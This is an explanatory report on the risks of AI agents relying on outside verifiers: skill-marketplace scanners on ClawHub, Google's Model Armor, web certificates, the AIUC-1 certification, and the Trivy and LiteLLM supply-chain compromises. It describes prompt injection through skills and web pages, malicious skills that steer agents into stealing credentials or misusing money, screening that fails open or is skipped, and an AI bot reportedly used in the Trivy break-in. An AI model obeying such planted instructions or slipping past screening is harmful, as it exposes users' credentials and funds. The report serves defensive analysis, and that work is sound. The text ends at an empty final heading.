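# Risks of relying on third-party verification services for AI agent safety

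## How AI agents come to act on another party's safety verdict

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as running commands, opening websites and, in some cases, spending its user's money. To do this safely, it needs to identify malicious code, fake websites and deceptive messages. The agent and the person running it usually rely on an outside service for this instead of checking for themselves, and that service may be wrong, hacked, offline or paid by the party it is judging.

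Visa's *What is Agentic Commerce?* lists booking travel among the everyday jobs that people can hand to agents. Suppose someone asks an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, for a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for three nights. The agent has no tool for comparing fares, so it looks for a skill, a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. It needs only two commands from OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation, one to search ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, and one to download the skill into its workspace. The travel skill's listing shows the status "Pass". By installing the skill, the agent accepts its first verdict, that somebody else looked at the code and found nothing seriously wrong.

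The agent then opens the airline's website. The agent's software relies on a second verdict when it checks a certificate, in which a company the user has probably never heard of vouches that the cryptographic key at the other end belongs to the airline. The text of the fare page can contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, so a careful operator will have a screening service inspect it before the model reads it. The service's report that it found no threat is the third verdict the agent relies on.

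At the payment step, the airline wants to know whether it is dealing with a legitimate agent or a fraudulent bot. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a procedure called "Know Your Agent", which Visa uses to vet AI companies. Under the scheme in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its requests. The merchant checks the signature and relies on Visa's vetting for the rest. If the user works for a company, its purchasing department may have already relied on another verdict by choosing the agent for its safety certificate.

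A verifier is a service that examines something, called the subject, and issues a judgement on it, called the verdict. The relying party is the person, company or program that acts on the verdict without repeating the check. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, also uses the terms "verifier" and "relying party". It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body for the internet, and describes how one machine can learn whether another is in a good state. The verifier first compares the evidence with its own policy and issues a result. The relying party then makes a second decision by comparing that result with a policy of its own. For example, a hospital could accept that a laptop runs approved software and still refuse to send it patient records. An agent that installs every skill with a "Pass" no longer makes this second decision.

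### Four kinds of verdict

An identity verdict, such as the airline's certificate, identifies who is at the other end. DigiCert, which issues such certificates, now also offers a credential for agents, which it presents in *Gain control of agent sprawl*. A relying party can infer little about conduct from identity, because a swindler who owns a web address can get a valid certificate for it.

Artifact verdicts are judgments about a piece of code or a file, usually made before anyone runs it. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, supplies them for ClawHub. When OpenClaw announced the partnership in February 2026, its rule was to automatically approve any skill that VirusTotal's AI reviewer judged "benign". The verdict matters because a skill runs with the agent's own access to tools and data. Ian Ahl, a security researcher quoted by The Hacker News, said that a malicious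 browser extension compromises one system, while a malicious skill may compromise every system for which the agent has credentials.

At runtime, an agent needs verdicts on particular messages or actions. Google Cloud sells these through Model Armor, which checks prompts on their way to a model and responses on their way back for prompt injection, malicious links and sensitive data. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service checks each message without the context of the earlier conversation and does not decode text disguised in an encoding such as Base64. It also only returns a verdict, so the software that called it has to do the blocking.

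Periodic certification covers a whole product and is repeated on a schedule. In 2025, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for agents. It has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests, according to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI, the British standards company, now also audits for it. The vendor decides which of its agents to submit, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent it is getting.

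Even with good verdicts of all four kinds, the agent could still book the wrong hotel. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes safe delegation as a chain in which the agent must interpret the request correctly, the user must have the authority to make it, each action must be permissible at the time, and someone or something must observe the result. Each verdict in the travel example supports one or two links in that chain.

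### Why agents and their operators outsource the check

An agent has no real alternative to relying on another party to establish identity. It cannot tell who owns a cryptographic key by examining the key, so someone who has already checked has to vouch for it.

Code is different, since a user could in principle read a skill before installing it. But few users are able to, and it is more efficient for a central scanner to check the files once than for thousands of users to read them separately. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill and checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package. If so, it gets the result immediately. The scanner also draws on information that no single user could have. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* gives an example result in which 62 out of 62 security vendors rated a skill clean. Hardly any company could run sixty scanners of its own, and vendors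 that pool their findings can use an attack on one customer to warn the others.

Companies buying agents face a similar problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that keeps a public registry of providers' security credentials, argues that displaying the AIUC-1 mark there will make a provider's agents easier to assess. Without a shared credential like this, every buyer would have to attack-test every vendor's product itself, and most would settle for a questionnaire instead.

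Independence is another argument for outside verification. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that when the acting model is the only judge of its own work, it makes the same errors in judging as in acting and has an incentive to rationalise what it did. If planted text has persuaded an agent to send a payment to the wrong account, the same agent is a poor choice to review that payment. The Hacker News reported a related criticism of OpenClaw by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, who said it left many security-critical decisions to the language model.

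Relying on an outside verdict is much better than the usual alternative, which is no check or a bad one, but it makes many users depend on the same check. If a thousand users each examined a skill carelessly, a few would probably still notice something odd, whereas a thousand agents can install the skill within hours if the one scanner they rely on misses the problem. This also makes the scanner worth attacking.

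### Five ways the arrangement fails

The most ordinary failure is an honest mistake by the verifier. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two ClawHub skills that posed as assistants for traders. Both contained the same malicious block of instructions, but ClawHub labeled one "Review" and the other "Pass". Errors also depend partly on how the verifier is tuned. Model Armor's customers choose how confident the filter must be before it flags a message. For applications like Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, Google Cloud recommends the "High" setting for prompt injection to avoid false alarms. At that setting the filter flags only near-certain violations, so an operator who follows the advice accepts some missed attacks.

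A compromised verifier is more dangerous, because an attacker who controls it can issue authentic-looking verdicts that serve the attack. This happened to DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates, and to the security scanner Trivy. Birkholz and colleagues state that their trust model assumes nobody has compromised the verifier since the relying party decided to trust its key. They also offer a stricter option, in which the verifier must first submit evidence about its own state. That helps, but the relying party must then be able to judge the evidence itself, which is the work it wanted to delegate.

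A verdict that was correct when issued can also become wrong, because the subject changes or new facts emerge. For this reason, OpenClaw has ClawHub's active skills rescanned every day. An AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest as well. A verifier can withdraw (revoke) a verdict before it expires, but this protects only the relying parties that learn of the withdrawal.

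The effect of an unreachable verifier depends on how verdicts are delivered. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish a "passport" model, in which the subject obtains a verdict and shows it to whoever asks, from a "background-check" model, in which the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer. Web certificates resemble the passport model, and Model Armor resembles the background-check model. Under the passport model, a relying party can still use an existing verdict when the verifier is unreachable, though that verdict may be out of date. The background-check model provides a fresh verdict but only works while the verifier is available.

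Software fails open if it proceeds when a check cannot be completed, and fails closed if it stops. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw and attributes it to the wish to "fail functional", that is, to keep the product running and limit administration and support costs. This wish is understandable, because when a screening service goes down, software that fails closed halts legitimate work along with the attacks. But if the software fails open, an attacker can try to knock the verifier offline instead of fooling it.

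Google Cloud's products differ in whether they block or allow requests when its screening service, Model Armor, fails. Administrators of Gemini Enterprise can choose either behaviour, and Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* gives "closed", which blocks requests, as the default for those who configure it through the programming interface and leave the setting blank. On the company's platform for developers, requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, according to *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Google Cloud also documents a routing mode for agents' tool calls that can skip screening without writing an error or a log entry, although none of the services it currently lists uses that mode. Even a "fail closed" setting may not take effect if the model decides whether to scan. The developer cdot65, who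 documents a scanning plug-in for OpenClaw, rules out that combination because no scan has failed if the model skips it during an outage, so the setting is never triggered.

A conflict of interest can skew a verdict without any accident or attack, because the verifier benefits when the verdict is favourable. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available, while the vendor being examined picks its own auditor. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders respond that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would bear losses on an agent they had certified too easily.

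### How web certificates work

The operator of a secure website generates a key pair, which consists of a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a message came from the holder of the private key. This check doesn't establish who the holder is, because an impostor can generate a key pair just as easily.

A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. The organisation that signs it, called a certificate authority (CA), should first check that the applicant controls the domain. CAs closely guard their most valuable key, the root key, and use it to sign an intermediate certificate, whose key signs website certificates day to day. A browser, or the networking code inside an agent, follows the signatures from the website's certificate through the intermediate to the root, then checks that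 the root is in its root store, the list of CAs it trusts. Mozilla ships such a list with Firefox, and other companies use the same list in their own products, though few users have ever looked at it.

Any CA on the list can normally "create certificates for any name" (*Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?*, 2024), so the airline depends on the most careless CA on the list as well as on the one it pays. If a CA issues a certificate without the airline's consent, whoever holds it can impersonate the airline. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) examines one safeguard, a public record in which a site's owner names the CAs that may issue certificates for it. But the CA itself checks that record, so the safeguard restrains an honest CA far better than a hacked one.

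This system is useful evidence about agents because its verifiers have been failing in public, and being disciplined for it, since at least the DigiNotar break-in of 2011. Browser makers decide which CAs stay in their root stores, and they require CAs to disclose incidents. CAs and browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, whose *March 2026 Mozilla News* (2026) advises having software enforce the rules instead of leaving them to manual interpretation, and setting reminders so that disclosures arrive on time. The rules are still growing, with a new version of Mozilla's policy in effect since 1 July 2026. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* explains that the new version should make CAs' operations easier for outsiders to understand and audit. By contrast, VirusTotal began scanning ClawHub only in February 2026, and AIUC-1 is barely older.

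Certificate authorities (CAs) have an easier question to answer than verifiers of agent software. A CA checks whether an applicant controls a domain name, which has a yes-or-no answer. No such test exists for whether a skill written partly in plain English is safe. Verifiers will therefore probably make more honest errors than CAs do, even when nobody is attacking them.

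## Malware scanners for agent skills on ClawHub

The OpenClaw agent runs on its user's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and send requests over the internet. Each of its skills is a folder containing a text file of instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, where anyone can publish them. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counted 18,412 skills on ClawHub on 9 March 2026. By the end of May there were more than 67,000. With that many skills, ClawHub depends on automated scanners to find the malicious ones.

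### Malicious skills in early 2026

The company Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to Koc, Erichsen and colleagues in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks. Some of these skills stole passwords, and others gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

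In a post of 2 February, VirusTotal (2026) described a single publisher, "hightower6eu", with 314 skills for tasks such as tracking cryptocurrency and analysing social media, and judged them all malicious. One of them, "Yahoo Finance", shows why ordinary antivirus software struggles with skills. The package contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. The harmful part was a written set-up instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted source. VirusTotal's AI reviewer, Code Insight, caught the skill by reading that instruction.

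VirusTotal's Code Insight had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds. VirusTotal distinguishes deliberate malware from carelessly written skills, such as those that expose passwords or ask for more access than they need. A scanner can easily misclassify one as the other because the difference is often the publisher's intent.

### How ClawHub scanned a new skill

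OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February 2026, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. OpenClaw said that as soon as someone published a skill, ClawHub packed the files into a ZIP archive in a fixed way, so that identical files always produced an identical archive. It then computed the archive's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the contents change.

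If VirusTotal had no Code Insight verdict for that fingerprint, ClawHub uploaded the whole package for a new analysis. Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, analysed SKILL.md first, then the scripts and other files it mentioned. It checked for behaviour such as running outside code, reading sensitive data or steering the agent into unsafe actions.

ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" verdict, put a warning on those labeled suspicious but left them available, and blocked downloads of those labeled malicious. No person had to look at a skill, though a publisher who disagreed with a verdict could email OpenClaw to ask for a review.

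The daily rescans were meant to catch clean skills that later became malicious. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described cloned skills to which attackers had later added credential-stealing code. One family of malicious skills had been downloaded 1.7 million times. A daily rescan limits how long such a change can go unnoticed, but it doesn't help users whose credentials have already been stolen.

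OpenClaw called the scanning "not a silver bullet" in its announcement, which Bernardo Quintero of VirusTotal also signed. It warned users, "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". OpenClaw explained that a skill that uses plain language to tell an agent to do something malicious will not match a virus signature, and that a carefully written prompt injection will not be in a database of known threats.

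VirusTotal's role then shrank. ClawHub added its own reviewer, ClawScan, which was issuing verdicts by late February. One version of OpenClaw's documentation describes VirusTotal as "telemetry", meaning supporting evidence that does not decide the outcome. A newer version leaves VirusTotal out of the audit and lists NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's own risk analysis.

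### Three scanners that rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* lets readers compare the scanners on the same skills. Koc and colleagues took the latest version of 67,453 public skills on 31 May 2026 and published each with the results of three kinds of scanner and ClawHub's final verdict. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
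|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files in the package, using about 70 antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Text and code, searched for risky patterns such as exposed passwords | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the access a skill asks for, judged partly by a language model | 32,856 | 48.7% |

Together, the scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the marketplace. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. VirusTotal and static analysis both flagged 586 skills, compared with about 343 if each had picked its skills at random. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for every pair of scanners.

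Koc and colleagues say the scanners disagree because they do different jobs, not because they are deficient. The authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are assessing their own employers' products. Their explanation is still plausible, because an antivirus engine looks for known malware while SkillSpector looks for excessive power, and a skill can have either problem without the other.

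ClawScan forms the final verdict by giving a language model the scanners' results and information about the skill's origin and any earlier moderation. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases. ClawScan rated 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. These verdicts are not a simple count of flags, since about a third of the clean skills had a SkillSpector flag and 50 of the malicious ones had no flag from any scanner.

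Individual cases show what affects ClawScan's ratings. One skill uses the login of an app the user already has open to copy the user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because it discloses what it does. ClawScan rated a Roku television remote control, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, suspicious because it did not properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands. ClawScan rated a third skill malicious for promoting ways around websites' defences against bots, although the skill might not harm the person installing it.

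One of the study's headline results is that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Koc and colleagues present this as evidence that the two detect different dangers. But the 6.8% is almost no indication of how well SkillSpector recognises malicious skills, because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 and the study counts a missing result as "not flagged". SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the malicious skills for which it did have a result.

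### Why the study gives no malware rate

Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how many skills on ClawHub are malicious. An estimate would require a detector known to be reliable, and their labels come from an automated review that no person has checked. A different model could move the line between clean and suspicious, where nearly all the skills lie. There is also a risk of circularity, because ClawScan's model reads the output of SkillSpector, which relies partly on a language model. Agreement between the two may only reflect a shared error. Researchers can still measure how much the scanners disagree without knowing which one is right.

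Other studies show that the share of skills judged suspicious or malicious depends heavily on the method. In March 2026 ClawHub's own scans flagged 46.8% of its skills, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. They took 2,887 flagged cases from several marketplaces where the skill belonged to a GitHub project, and checked whether the rest of the project explained the skill's behaviour. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) tested a new detector on 30,228 ClawHub skills. The detector flagged 101, and the researchers confirmed 48 of them as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills tested. This is a minimum, since the detector may have missed others.

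These figures are hard to reconcile with the 12% and 17% from early February, but ClawHub had since removed or blocked the skills from the first campaigns and added tens of thousands of new ones.

### Five malicious skills that stayed available

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defences, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two were assistants for traders that carried the same malicious instructions under different labels and installed software that steals data from Apple computers. A third delivered similar malware, and its publisher had built it to evade automated inspection.

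The other two skills used the agent to make money. One was presented as an adviser on banks and brokerages, but all its recommendations went through links that paid its publisher. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. An antivirus engine can detect little in skills like these because the harm comes from the advice and the trades.

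Unit 42 reported all five skills to ClawHub. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts involved, and on 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help to screen skills. These five cases do not show how many others remained. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to publicise failures, but OpenClaw's decision to delete all five skills supports Unit 42's findings.

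### What a scanner's errors mean in practice

A scanner's error rates can be misleading when malicious skills are rare. As an invented example, suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
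| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged skills, 90 are malicious, or about 15%. The scanner correctly clears 95% of harmless skills, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber its correct ones. If 0.2% of skills were malicious, which is closer to the confirmed share on ClawHub, 18 of 517 flags would be correct. Users who see that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore them, as software engineers often do, according to Koc and colleagues.

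Approval is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a random skill is malicious from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. But the risk adds up. A company that installs 50 approved skills at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, compared with about 39% if nobody had scanned them.

Real scanners do not clearly perform better than the invented one. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on skills already labelled malicious or benign. Cisco's skill-scanner, the best detector in use at any marketplace, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. In the invented marketplace, it would catch 95 malicious skills and raise about 1,760 false alarms, so only 5% of its flags would be correct. The best detector overall, a community project called skill-vetter that no marketplace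 had adopted, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the detector's language model. Tencent's scanner, which ClawHub uses, had an F1 score of 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another on the same set of real-world skills. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more malicious skills and raises fewer false alarms. A user who knows only the scanner's name therefore knows little about how accurate its verdict is.

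### When a second scanner helps

The obvious remedy is to add a second scanner and block any skill that either one flags. Suppose the second scanner also misses 10% of malicious skills. The first scanner missed 10 malicious skills in the hypothetical marketplace, and the added protection depends on how many of those 10 the second one catches.

If the scanners' errors are independent, the second catches nine of the 10 malicious skills that the first missed, and the marketplace approves about one. If both scanners have the same blind spots, the second misses nearly all 10. If it misses half of them, five get through. The second scanner's overall detection rate is 90% in every case, so a marketplace can't tell from that rate alone how much protection the scanner would add.

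A second scanner also adds false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, independently of the first, the two together flag about 965 of them instead of 495. A marketplace can avoid this by letting one check overrule another, but that may also remove correct alarms. Yang and colleagues found both designs in use. In Cisco's scanner, a language model can add findings but not remove them, which fits its low miss rate and many false alarms. SkillSpector's second stage discards findings it rates as unconvincing. Some of the misses that Yang and colleagues analysed happened because a detector identified the threat but then classified it as harmless.

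The low overlap in *ClawHub Security Signals* mainly shows that the scanners raise different false alarms, because most of the flagged skills are probably harmless. It doesn't prove that each scanner catches attacks the others miss. Testing that would require running them all on skills known to be malicious. The closest thing in the dataset is the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, and the other two scanners together flagged only six more. This is weak evidence, because SkillSpector has missing results and ClawScan had seen VirusTotal's findings before it decided.

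The scanners are likely to share some blind spots. All three scanners examine the package, and none fully observes what an agent does when it uses the skill. ClawScan also starts from the other scanners' reports, so a threat that they all miss reaches it with three clean results. One skill, which Unit 42 found had been built to escape inspection, got past both VirusTotal and ClawScan.

Koc and colleagues recommend using checks that look at different things and having people decide disputed cases. They think running a skill in an isolated environment and watching its behaviour is the most accurate test, but expensive for a whole marketplace. A cheaper option is to reject whatever a scanner cannot read. Tencent's scanner cannot inspect compiled Python files, for example, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem.

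### Who answers for a "benign" label

If a skill labelled "benign" steals a user's passwords, the scanner's terms offer the user little help. Under VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021), since replaced, people used the service at their own risk. VirusTotal did not guarantee that its results were "accurate, reliable or correct" and excluded liability for losses as far as the law allowed. It also barred people from using the service to test antivirus scanners, which made it harder for outsiders to check the accuracy of its verdicts.

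The newer terms, from Google, cap liability instead of excluding it. According to an extract slowlytom posted in *Any liability on behalf of the service is only limited*, the cap is what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, or $5,000 for free services. The customer would normally be whoever sends files to VirusTotal, which for a ClawHub skill is the marketplace. The person who installed the skill may have no contract with VirusTotal, and whether they could still sue depends on negligence law.

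ClawHub has a stronger connection to the user because it displays the label, and its ClawScan now determines what that label is. OpenClaw nevertheless describes its audits as "not a guarantee" that a release is free of risk. "Pass" means only that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and ClawHub hides low-confidence findings. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub may hide skills and ban publishers, but it does not maintain or repair other people's code. These measures protect future users but do not compensate people who used the skills earlier.

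Browser makers require web certificate authorities to report incidents, but under OpenClaw's *Security* policy, vulnerabilities in the ClawHub service, including its scanning, are "not publicly disclosed by default". Users deciding how far to trust the label may therefore never hear about a flaw that affected it.

That leaves most of the responsibility with users. OpenClaw advises them to install only content they "understand and trust", which is sensible for programmers who can read the code, but most people rely on the label because they can't. Even a favourable verdict can contain warnings that only a careful reader would notice. In February 2026, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page for one skill gave the verdict "benign" with medium confidence, then listed documentation gaps and privacy points to review before installing. An agent that checks only for the word "benign" would install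 the skill without telling its user about these warnings.

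## The Trivy compromise: a security scanner used to attack its users

ClawHub's users see the verdict of a scanner that runs on someone else's computers, but many software developers run scanners on their own systems. One of the most popular is Trivy, a free, open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of Trivy that stole passwords and access keys from the systems that ran them.

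### Why attackers target scanners

Developers often run Trivy in a CI/CD pipeline, an automated sequence of steps that builds, tests and publishes software whenever someone changes the code. The pipeline starts the scanner without human approval. It often holds secrets, such as the keys for publishing a new release or managing cloud servers, and the scanner can access them unless the developers prevent it.

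A scanner also attracts little suspicion, because it has to open many files to do its job and the developers who installed it already trust it. Cyber Daily quoted Cory Michal, security chief at the software company AppOmni, as saying that the compromise could affect many organisations at once because so many pipelines include Trivy. According to the security company ARMO, Trivy has been downloaded more than 100 million times from Docker Hub alone.

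### Two break-ins in three weeks

In late February 2026, a bot exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and stole a privileged access token, which works like a password for software. ARMO describes the bot as an autonomous AI agent. SecurityWeek reported that the campaign also put a long plain-language prompt into two malicious versions of Trivy's code-editor extension, presumably to manipulate developers' AI assistants.

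The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). According to the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the likely reason is that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so an attacker with one working token could have stolen the replacements as the team created them.

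On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two add-ons that run or install Trivy in pipelines on the code-hosting platform GitHub. Each version of an add-on has a tag, a label that points to a particular copy of the code. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious copies, so a pipeline that had used the same version for years now ran the attackers' code.

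| Altered component | First available | Approximate time live |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March | 3 hours |
| trivy-action | 19 March | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March | 10 hours |

Aqua Security says the team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but by its own figures trivy-action remained dangerous until 05:40 the next morning. The attackers returned on 22 March, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

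In the altered trivy-action, the malicious code ran first and sent the stolen secrets to a web address that resembled Aqua's. The real scan then ran, so users saw the results they expected.

Nobody knows how many users the attack exposed, because Aqua has no comprehensive record of who uses Trivy. The best available measurement comes from *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026), which analysed the logs of 767 popular public GitHub projects that used the add-ons. Of these, 45 had run a malicious version, and five of the 45 had given the affected job access to their own secrets, such as cloud or publishing keys. The count leaves out private projects and anyone who ran Trivy without the add-ons, so the rate among companies could be quite different.

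### How the attack reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a code library that lets programs, including many AI agents, use more than 100 language models through a single interface. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. Both versions stole credentials, as the altered Trivy had.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy. Their company, which reportedly used the compliance vendor Delve, ran Trivy in its pipeline without specifying a version. The scan ran in the same environment as the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers stole those keys through a compromised Trivy and used them to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM.

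They describe this as their current understanding. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states the link to Trivy as fact, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) attributes both attacks to the same campaign. The link is therefore well supported, although the public evidence doesn't include a record of the theft.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, whereas all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 a minute. The number of people affected is probably much lower than the number of downloads, since a pipeline may download the package again every time it runs.

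In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the LiteLLM attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK cautioned that its figures were a reconstruction of who was exposed and needed independent verification, so they are not a count of confirmed victims.

Some of those exposed had never chosen to use LiteLLM, because other software, such as agent frameworks, installs it automatically. Someone running an agent could therefore lose their cloud keys because of an attack on a scanner they had never used. The damage could have been worse if a bug in the malicious LiteLLM had not crashed people's machines, which is how they noticed it, according to Trend Micro.

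### Harm that does not depend on the verdict

The altered Trivy could steal from anyone who ran it, including developers who ignored its reports. A wrong verdict harms only the people who act on it, so if ClawHub gives a malicious skill a "Pass", a user who never installs the skill loses nothing. Trivy's reports may have been accurate even after it was altered, so a scanner's detection rate doesn't measure this risk. The risk depends on how well the scanner's maintainers protect it and what it can access while it runs.

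This weakens the case for adding a second scanner, which attackers could also compromise. If each scanner had a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the other, a company that ran both would have about a 2% chance of running at least one compromised scanner that year. The same campaign also compromised KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx, so some companies could have run two compromised scanners at once.

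The risk also depends on where the verifier runs. An attacker who controlled a remote service like VirusTotal could read the files that customers sent and falsify the results, but could not use it to search their computers. A scanning plug-in that runs inside an agent is more like Trivy, because it may have the same access to files and accounts as the agent.

### Which defences would have helped

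The simplest defence is to pin a program, which means specifying the exact copy to use by a fingerprint of its contents. Moving a tag then has no effect, and most pipelines that had pinned trivy-action this way were safe. But copies of trivy-action from before April 2025 fetched setup-trivy by its tag, so a pipeline pinned to one of them could still run malicious code. And in the open-source project k8gb, an automatic update tool proposed changing the fingerprint to that of a malicious copy, and the pipeline ran that copy.

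A pinned program also gets no security fixes until someone updates it. PyPI recommends "cooldowns", in which a computer installs only versions that have been public for a few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4 and both malicious versions of LiteLLM. It might not have stopped the altered copies of trivy-action, because the attackers gave them the dates of the original releases. Cooldowns also delay urgent fixes unless the user makes an exception.

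Running the scanner without secrets would have helped the most. In 40 of the 45 affected projects that Sharma found, the job had no secrets of its own, so the attackers could get little more than the token that GitHub automatically gives every job. The same precaution would have prevented Trivy from accessing LiteLLM's publishing keys. The drawback is that developers have to split their pipelines into separate jobs. If a scan needs a credential, for example to open a private file, they also have to create one that allows nothing else.

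Restricting network access would have helped in many cases. Sharma, whose company StepSecurity sells a tool for this, points out that a list of approved addresses would have blocked the connection to the attackers' server. But if the malware found a suitable GitHub token, it could instead upload the stolen data to a new public project on the victim's own account, and many pipelines need to allow connections to GitHub. Blocking all network access during the scan is safer, but a separate step then has to download the current list of vulnerabilities beforehand.

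Signed releases would have done little to protect users from Trivy 0.69.4. A signature can show that a file came from the project's release pipeline, but the attackers used that pipeline to build the malicious version. GitHub's advisory therefore tells users to check that the signature on an older version dates from before the attack, which requires knowing when the attack happened. Signatures would have been more useful against the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, because the attackers bypassed the release process and uploaded them directly to PyPI. A user who required proof of origin could have rejected them.

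LiteLLM began signing its Docker releases after that attack, but in October 2026 attackers compromised it again, this time without using Trivy. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that LiteLLM had accidentally published a key in May and failed to revoke it. The attackers used the key to reach an account with full control of LiteLLM's code. They then pointed the release pipeline at their own code, and the pipeline built and signed the malicious version.

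A more thorough defence is to run the scanner in an isolated environment where it can only produce a report. A separate system, which holds the publishing keys, uses that report to determine whether to release the software. After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments and began replacing its long-lived publishing keys with temporary ones. This arrangement takes more work to build and maintain, but it would have stopped Trivy from taking the publishing keys. A compromised scanner could still report that dangerous software was safe, and the separation offers no protection when attackers control the release system itself, as they did in October.

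### What Aqua disclosed and what users could recover

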